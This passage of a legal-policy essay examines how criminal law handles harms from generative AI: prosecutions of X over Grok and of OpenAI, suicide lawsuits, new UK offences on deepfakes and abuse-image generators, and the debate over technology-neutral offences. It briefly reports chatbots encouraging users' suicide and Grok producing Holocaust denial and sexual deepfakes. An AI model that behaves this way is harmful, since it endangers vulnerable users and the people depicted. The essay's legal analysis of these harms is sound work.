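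After a death, a prosecutor would have more options, because some offences do not require intention. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company is guilty if the way its senior managers organise its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care. The duties covered include those of a business that supplies goods or services. If managers had received repeated reports that their chatbot was encouraging users to kill themselves, and had decided not to fix it because they would lose too many customers, this existing offence could apply. The prosecution would still have to prove that the messages caused the death. For an individual, England's offence of encouraging suicide requires an intention to encourage it, which raises the same difficulty as Chail's case.

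Regulation of these tools has also been patchy. Osborne Clarke explains that a chatbot falls outside Britain's Online Safety Act if it talks only to its own user, does not search several websites or databases and does not generate pornography. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to extend the Online Safety Act's duties to AI services but does not itself impose them.

### Criminal inquiries into AI companies

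Prosecutors in at least two countries have nevertheless begun investigating companies over what their models produced. A company may be under investigation for years without being charged, and may never be tried, although headlines often make an investigation sound like an accusation in court.

The largest inquiry concerns X and Grok. Paris prosecutors began investigating X over its algorithms in 2025 and widened the inquiry after Grok produced Holocaust denial in French and, around the turn of the year, large numbers of sexual deepfakes. On 3 February 2026 investigators searched the company's Paris offices. The suspected offences included complicity in possessing and distributing CSAM, the publication of sexual deepfakes and the denial of crimes against humanity. Prosecutors summoned Elon Musk and Linda Yaccarino, the former chief executive of X, to voluntary interviews in April. X denied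 wrongdoing.

A search and a summons of this kind come before any charge. In France, an investigating judge may next place a suspect under formal investigation, which requires serious or consistent evidence but is not a verdict. Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, reached that stage in August 2024 on similar allegations of complicity in his users' crimes.

The complicity theory is stronger against X than against the developer in the German baseline scenario. X ran Grok on its own service, where the requests for the pictures and the replies were public, so the company could hardly say it had no means of knowing. But French complicity also requires the helper to act knowingly, so prosecutors would have to establish who at the company knew what, when they knew it, and what they then did. The time between the first reports and the first effective restrictions may be the most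 important evidence.

In Britain the known inquiries into the Grok scandal are regulatory. Ofcom opened one into X in January 2026, and *Intimate Image Abuse*, a note by the law firm Wiggin, mentions another by the data protection regulator into X and xAI. These can lead to fines without a criminal conviction. The law firm Mills & Reeve thinks that many of the Grok images would meet the definition in the new intimate-image offences, but those offences are aimed mainly at the users who created or requested the images. The offence of supplying a nudification tool did not exist when the scandal broke and cannot apply to what a company did before 29 June 2026.

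The other inquiry concerns a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The student accused of the shooting had used ChatGPT beforehand. A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He said that a person who had given the same answers would face a murder charge. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had answered questions factually, with information available elsewhere, and had not encouraged a crime.

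Uthmeier's comparison leaves out knowledge and intent. A person who answered those questions would be guilty of murder only if he knew what the answers were for and meant to help. If he had merely told a stranger when a building was busy, he would have committed no crime. American law generally makes a company liable for the crimes of its employees, but ChatGPT is not an employee, so a prosecutor would need to find a person at OpenAI with a guilty mind. There might be one if the company's systems had flagged the conversation and an employee had read it and done nothing. Even then, failing to report a danger is usually a crime only where the law imposes a duty to act.

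Families have mostly gone to the civil courts after suicides. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 over the death of her fourteen-year-old son, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The parents of Adam Raine, who was sixteen, sued OpenAI in August 2025. A family can win a civil case by proving that the product was defective or the company careless. The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal case, and the family does not have to show that anybody intended harm. No criminal court appears to have convicted an AI company or any of its officers over something a model produced.

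## Extending old law or writing new offences: the arguments compared

When no existing offence clearly fits what somebody did with a generative model, prosecutors can ask a court to read an old offence broadly, or wait for the legislature to write a new one. The case for extending old law rests on three premises:

1. Prosecutors can use an old offence as soon as somebody does harm, whereas a new one takes years to arrive and applies only to later conduct.
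2. An offence written in general words outlasts any particular tool.
3. Statutes written for one technology mostly duplicate offences that already exist.

If all this is true, courts should do most of the adapting and legislatures should rarely intervene. The case for new offences also has three premises:

1. People need fair warning of what is criminal, and a strained reading of an old offence does not give it.
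2. Courts cannot use old offences against people who only prepare a harm or supply the means for it.
3. A conviction should name the wrong that the defendant did.

On this view, the legislature should write a new offence whenever a technology makes a new kind of harm possible.

The dispute conflates whether a court or a legislature should change the law with whether the offence should mention the technology. A legislature can write a new offence in technology-neutral words. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* was Parliament's response to AI, but it forbids making or adapting "a thing" for creating abuse images and does not mention AI. Italy's 2025 article is also new, but it applies only to fakes made with AI. Some of the premises above support legislation but not an offence that names a technology.

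### The years between harm and statute

Legislating against AI-generated CSAM has been slow. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found a guide in March 2023 to making CSAM with a mainstream image model, which offenders were sharing widely on dark web forums. In May it found another, on building a model from one's own collection of abuse images. The IWF asked for new offences that October. Conservative ministers promised in April 2024 to extend the law on paedophile manuals, according to the Youth Justice Legal Centre's note *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), but they lost office in July without doing so. Parliament passed the Act almost three years after the May guide appeared. In late August 2026, the official text of *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 5* still marked the offence on image-generators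 as "Prospective".

The table sets these dates beside those for making a sexual deepfake of an adult without sharing it.

| | Child abuse image-generators | Making a sexual deepfake of an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Early sign of the harm | Guide to building such models, May 2023 | London intern jailed over fakes of a colleague, 2018 |
| Government promise | February 2025 | April 2024, repeated January 2025 |
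| Statute | 29 April 2026 | 19 June 2025 |
| In force | Not by 25 August 2026 | 6 February 2026 |
| What old law caught meanwhile | Making, possessing or sharing the pictures | Harassment and, from January 2024, sharing |
| What it missed | The models and the guides | Making a fake and keeping it |

Old law covered more of the conduct in the first column than one might expect. Someone who followed the May guide could already be prosecuted for possessing the abuse images he trained the model on, even if he never generated a picture. The law did not cover people who traded the finished models, some of whom made large profits, according to the factsheet.

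Drafting took little of this time. Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act* records that the House of Lords agreed to the relevant amendment on 5 February 2025, and the offences took effect on 6 February 2026. Governments spent the other seven years deciding what to do.

Courts can be slow too. The Court of Appeal decided that Fellows's computer files were copies of photographs in September 1996, two years after Parliament had settled the matter by statute. Meta reported Anderegg's account in October 2023, and the appeal court ruled on a single count against him in August 2026, before he had been tried. Those 34 months are about as long as Parliament took to get from the May guide to the Act. Extending an old offence lets prosecutors bring a charge at once, but everyone else may wait years to learn whether the charge was legally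 valid.

### Whether general words last

The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses has the best-known argument against relying on technology-neutral wording. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) points out that new technology can create a need for special rules, make it uncertain how old rules apply, leave them covering too much or too little, or make them obsolete. Drafters hope that neutral wording will prevent the last three problems. She thinks it can treat the technologies that exist when a law is written fairly, but can't be relied on for technologies nobody has thought of.

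She imagines a law requiring every new car to have anti-lock brakes. A technology-neutral version would instead require every car to stop within a certain distance on a wet road. That works until somebody invents a car that stops slowly but bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. A drafter who kept making the wording more general would eventually reach a rule that everybody must act to preserve human life. No invention would make that rule obsolete, but it wouldn't tell a car maker what to do. A criminal offence worded that broadly would also fail because nobody could foresee what it covered.

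Her practical advice is to write rules as generally as possible while keeping them workable, and to avoid words that only happen to match what the drafter means. Canada's intimate-image offence shows why. It covered a recording made "by any means", but it still required a recording. In 2015 almost every convincing nude picture of a real woman was a recording, so the word stood in for something like "convincing picture". Once software could make such pictures without recording anyone, prosecutors lost. The British definition drafted in 1994 depends on how an image looks, and it still works.

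General words last if the drafter was general about the right thing, which is easier to see in hindsight. Bennett Moses remarks that no lawmaker in 1800 would have questioned the word "mother" on the ground that one woman might someday carry another's genetic child.

Because drafting will always fall short, she would have expert agencies update detailed rules, law reform bodies look for gaps, and judges read rules in light of their purpose. Judges can also extend a common-law rule by analogy when its purpose fits a new case. This part of her remedy is mostly unavailable in criminal law, because judges may not go beyond an offence's words.

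### Should an offence expire with its technology?

Bennett Moses doubts that neutral drafting can do what its supporters hope, and the American law professor Paul Ohm questions whether it is always desirable. His article in the Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010) concerns surveillance powers. His main example is a 1994 American law that required telecommunications companies to build networks the police could wiretap. Congress was worried about digital telephone exchanges but wrote the law in neutral terms, and in 2005 regulators applied it to broadband and internet calls, which had hardly come up in the hearings. Ohm argues that a neutral law avoids covering too little by covering too much, and that over time it is applied to situations further from the evidence that justified it.

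A law that names a technology falls out of use when the technology does. Ohm calls this a "technology sunset" and thinks it is healthy, because the government has to make its case to the legislature again.

Supporters of neutral drafting reply that laws written for specific technologies make arbitrary distinctions. American intelligence officials complained that they needed court approval to intercept some foreigners' calls carried by cable, but not the same calls carried by satellite. Ohm answers that some differences between technologies deserve different treatment, and that the officials may have exaggerated how much had changed since Congress drew the line. But Maryland's heavier penalty for impersonating somebody with AI looks arbitrary.

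Ohm's argument may not carry over to criminal offences. The state loses a power over citizens when either a surveillance power or an offence lapses, but when an offence lapses, victims may also lose protection. Ohm accepts that specific laws are safe only if adequate "background rules" remain when they expire. For American surveillance, he relies on the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches and on the caution of telephone companies that fear lawsuits.

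If a specific criminal offence lapses, the old general offences still apply, but they cover some harms better than others. If a statute on voice-cloning scams became obsolete, fraud would still cover nearly every case. But without England's offence of creating sexual deepfakes, a woman whose colleague made fakes of her in private would have no offence to report, as was the case before 2026. Expiry is therefore hardest to justify for the offences that legislatures had most reason to create.

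Ohm also argues that a judge's mistake about technology affects one case, and later litigants can expose it, whereas a legislature's mistake affects everybody and is hard to undo. This contrast is weaker for appeal courts in criminal cases. English courts, for example, have applied the broad reading of "make" in *Bowden* since 1999.

### Whether new statutes duplicate old ones

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues for leaving the law alone. He finds that people have repeatedly marvelled at an invention, then feared it, then legislated, from the printing press to ChatGPT. He argues that lawmakers can't gather the knowledge needed to regulate a fast-moving technology well, and that large companies tend to shape the resulting rules. He would rather rely on old general law, since "Fraud is still fraud. Harm is still harm." He accepts that the law must sometimes change, but thinks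 such changes should be rare, modest and general.

Existing law covers fraud, so prosecutors needed no new offence for Michael Smith's streaming scheme. But harmful conduct is often not a crime, and prosecutors found only an offence about disturbing schools to cover the fake recording of Eric Eiswert.

Dickinson's argument has a deeper problem when applied to crime. He mainly defends the common law, which judges build up case by case, and which works well where judges may recognise a new wrong. A civil court can award damages for something nobody has sued over before, but a criminal court can't create a new crime in this way. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1812 that federal courts have no power to create offences, and English judges have since given up that power, so waiting for judges will not help if no offence covers the conduct.

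Some duplication is also deliberate. The factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says prosecutors could already charge people who run abuse websites, usually with offences about indecent images. Ministers wanted a separate offence because they thought the old charges did not reflect how serious this conduct is, so their argument was about labels and sentences rather than a gap in the law.

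### Fair warning in practice

Fair warning is a good reason for judges not to stretch a statute, but it doesn't show that the legislature should write a new offence, because amending a definition gives as much notice. Anyone who read the 1994 definition would have understood that it covered realistic generated images. A new offence can give very little notice if its key words are vague, as "for use as" is in the law on nudification tools.

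Warning also depends on people knowing which offences are in force. In October 2026 a British government spokesperson said that the authorities had banned AI models used to generate abuse images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian report. Six weeks earlier, the offence had no start date. Unless ministers had brought it into force in between, the statement was premature and would have misled ordinary readers about the law.

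### Preparation and supply

Courts could do little about suppliers under existing law. No reading of "make an indecent photograph" covers someone who writes a guide, and sellers seldom know enough about a user's plans to be accomplices.

But legislatures have long written offences of preparation without naming a technology. Under the Fraud Act 2006 it is a crime to possess any article for use in fraud, and a more serious one to make or supply an article knowing that it is designed or adapted for fraud. "Article" includes programs and data, so a person who adapts voice-cloning software for fraudsters and sells it to them already commits an offence. The Computer Misuse Act has a similar offence for hacking tools.

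If Parliament had written the same kind of offence for indecent images in 2006, it would not have needed section 72. In 2015 it excluded pseudo-photographs from the law on manuals. Lawmakers had known about fabricated images for more than twenty years by then, so the gap existed before image generators exposed it. The premise about suppliers shows that only a legislature could have closed the gap, and that it could have done so years earlier in neutral words.

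### What the figures can show

Campaigners for new offences often point to rising numbers. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. That comparison covers only still images, and 2025 was a low year for them. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (IWF, 2026) gives 8,029 images and videos together for 2025, up 14 per cent on 2024. The government's factsheet gives 3,443 videos for 2025, up 26,385 per cent. These percentages imply that there were 13 videos and about 7,000 still images in 2024.

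| IWF count | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated still images | about 7,000 | 4,586, later given as 4,512 | 6,310 |
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 | not included |
| Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 | 491 | not included |

Still images fell by about a third in 2025, while videos rose from almost none to thousands. Much of the 2024 total may come from a single study, in which analysts spent 30 days on one dark web forum. The counts depend partly on where analysts look, and they miss material that people make offline and never post. They also don't show how many children are involved, because some creators produce large sets of pictures of the same child, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

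The number of reports is a different measure, since one report may lead to a page with hundreds of images. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports for 2025. That was about one in 630 of all reports in which the IWF confirmed abuse material or links to it.

American figures need even more care. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline, counted about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. According to the press, Amazon submitted the vast majority of the 2025 reports after checking data it had collected for training AI models against known abuse images. Most of the increase therefore seems to concern existing pictures found in training data, and is weak evidence of how many people generated new ones.

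No official count of prosecutions over AI-made images appears to exist for England and Wales. Court statistics are grouped by the offence charged, and prosecutors charge the same offence whether the defendant generated an image or downloaded it. South Korean police can count their cases because sexual deepfakes are a separate offence there. This is a modest argument for separate offences, since nobody can tell whether a law is working without knowing how often the police use it.

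Even perfect figures would not settle whether old law has failed. Nearly all the realistic pictures in the IWF's counts were already illegal in Britain. The growth in their number suggests that banning the pictures has not stopped people from making them, and a second ban on the same conduct would probably do no better. An offence aimed at the trade in models might do more, but figures from a period when it was not in force cannot show whether it would.

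### Naming the wrong, and children who fake their classmates

English lawyers call the remaining premise fair labelling, the principle that the public and the victim should be able to learn from a conviction roughly what the offender did. Extended offences often make this difficult. The Taiwanese YouTuber was convicted of misusing personal data, and the Maryland athletic director of disturbing a school. But defining an offence by the tool used doesn't necessarily identify the wrong either. The YouTuber wronged those women by using their faces for pornography without their consent, and the wrong would have been the same if he had edited every frame by hand.

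The label attached to an old offence matters most when the offender is a child, because it can overstate the wrong. In September 2023 families in Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, discovered that schoolchildren had used an AI app to make nude images of more than twenty local girls and had shared them on WhatsApp. Spanish law already treated realistic sexual images of children as child pornography, and it holds children criminally responsible from the age of fourteen. In 2024 a youth court in Badajoz found fifteen minors responsible for 20 counts of creating child abuse images and 20 of offences against the girls' moral integrity. It gave each of them a year's probation, with classes on equality and the responsible use of technology.

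Prosecutors in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, took a similar approach that December. They accused two boys, aged fourteen at the time of the alleged acts, of using AI to make 347 sexual images and videos of 60 girls, nearly all of them under eighteen. The charges included 59 counts of sexual abuse of children. In Louisiana, by contrast, authorities used a recent state law in 2025 to charge two middle-school boys with spreading images created by AI. That charge describes what the boys allegedly did without putting them in the same category as men who film the abuse of children.

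In England, the offence depends heavily on the victim's age. If a sixteen-year-old generates a naked picture of a classmate who has just turned eighteen, he commits the new offence of creating an intimate image of an adult, which lawmakers kept out of the Crown Court. If she is seventeen, he has made an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child, for which an adult could get ten years. The Youth Justice Legal Centre warns that children may face such charges for conduct Parliament never had in mind. It says a child can follow an online tutorial and make hundreds of pictures in the most serious category in one session, often without understanding the legal consequences.

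The victims are usually children as well, and they need protection. In the first half of 2026, Report Remove, a British service for under-18s, received 420 reports from children who believed somebody had faked sexual images of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of these images may not have involved AI. The service had confirmed 268 such reports as abuse material by the end of June, according to the local safeguarding board ESCB.

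A legal system can show restraint towards young offenders in defining the offence, deciding whom to charge or passing sentence. The Badajoz court did so at sentencing. The Youth Justice Legal Centre tells defence lawyers to press for diversion, meaning a response outside court, and to check whether a picture counts as a pseudo-photograph. Under English law, a defendant under eighteen goes on the sex offenders' register for this offence only if sentenced to at least twelve months in custody. These protections leave much to the discretion of police and judges. A legislature could instead create a lesser offence for minors who fake images of people near their own age. Such an offence would be worth having and would not need to mention AI.

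### One video call under three kinds of offence

Suppose software can replace a caller's face and voice during a live video call, so that he can answer questions while impersonating someone else. Criminals have already done something close to this. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about HK$200 million after a video meeting with fake colleagues. Police thought the fraudsters had recorded the video in advance.

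People can use generative AI to disguise themselves on calls for different purposes. One caller might pose as a finance director and tell a clerk to pay an invoice. Another might appear undressed to strangers on a chat site, with the face of a woman he knows. A third might join a staff meeting as the head teacher and make racist remarks to ruin her. A fourth might use an invented face because a violent former partner is looking for her.

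| | Neutral offence (English fraud) | Amended definition (English intimate images) | AI-specific offence (Maryland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake finance director | Crime | Not covered | Crime |
| Fake naked woman | Not covered, unless he seeks money | Probably a crime | Possibly a crime |
| Fake head teacher | Only if he means to cost her money | Not covered | Crime, if he had fraudulent intent |
| Woman in hiding | No crime | No crime | No crime |

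Fraud law easily covers the finance director's case, whatever software was used. But it protects people's money rather than their likeness, so it offers little help to the head teacher and none to the woman shown naked.

The amended definition helps the naked woman because showing an image to somebody counts as sharing it. The caller could argue that a live picture that leaves no file is not a film, but that argument seems weak after the Canadian ruling on FaceTime and the English ruling in *Smith*. The definition does not cover cloned voices or pictures that are not intimate.

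Maryland's offence is the only one of the three that clearly fits the head teacher's case, because it does not require financial harm. Whether it covers the naked woman's case depends on what "fraudulent intent" means when the caller wants no money. Italy's offence requires the offender to distribute the falsified material, and a single live call to a clerk may not count as distribution. The two offences, both written to punish AI fakes, could therefore treat the same call differently.

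An offence that names AI requires proof that AI was used, which is harder to establish for a live call than for a recording. If nobody saved the call, the prosecution has only the memories of the people on it and whatever software the police find on the caller's computer. In a fraud trial, this would matter only for proving who made the call. Under the Maryland offence, the jury must also be sure that the caller used AI or a deepfake. A defendant could say that he is a good mimic, and if the jury could not rule that out, only the lesser offence would remain.

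The problem may eventually reverse if phones come to use AI routinely to sharpen callers' faces and clean up their voices, because almost any impostor who makes a call will then have used AI. Unless courts require the AI to have done the impersonating, the heavier penalty would apply to nearly all of them, including people who did the mimicry themselves, whom the legislature meant to treat more leniently.
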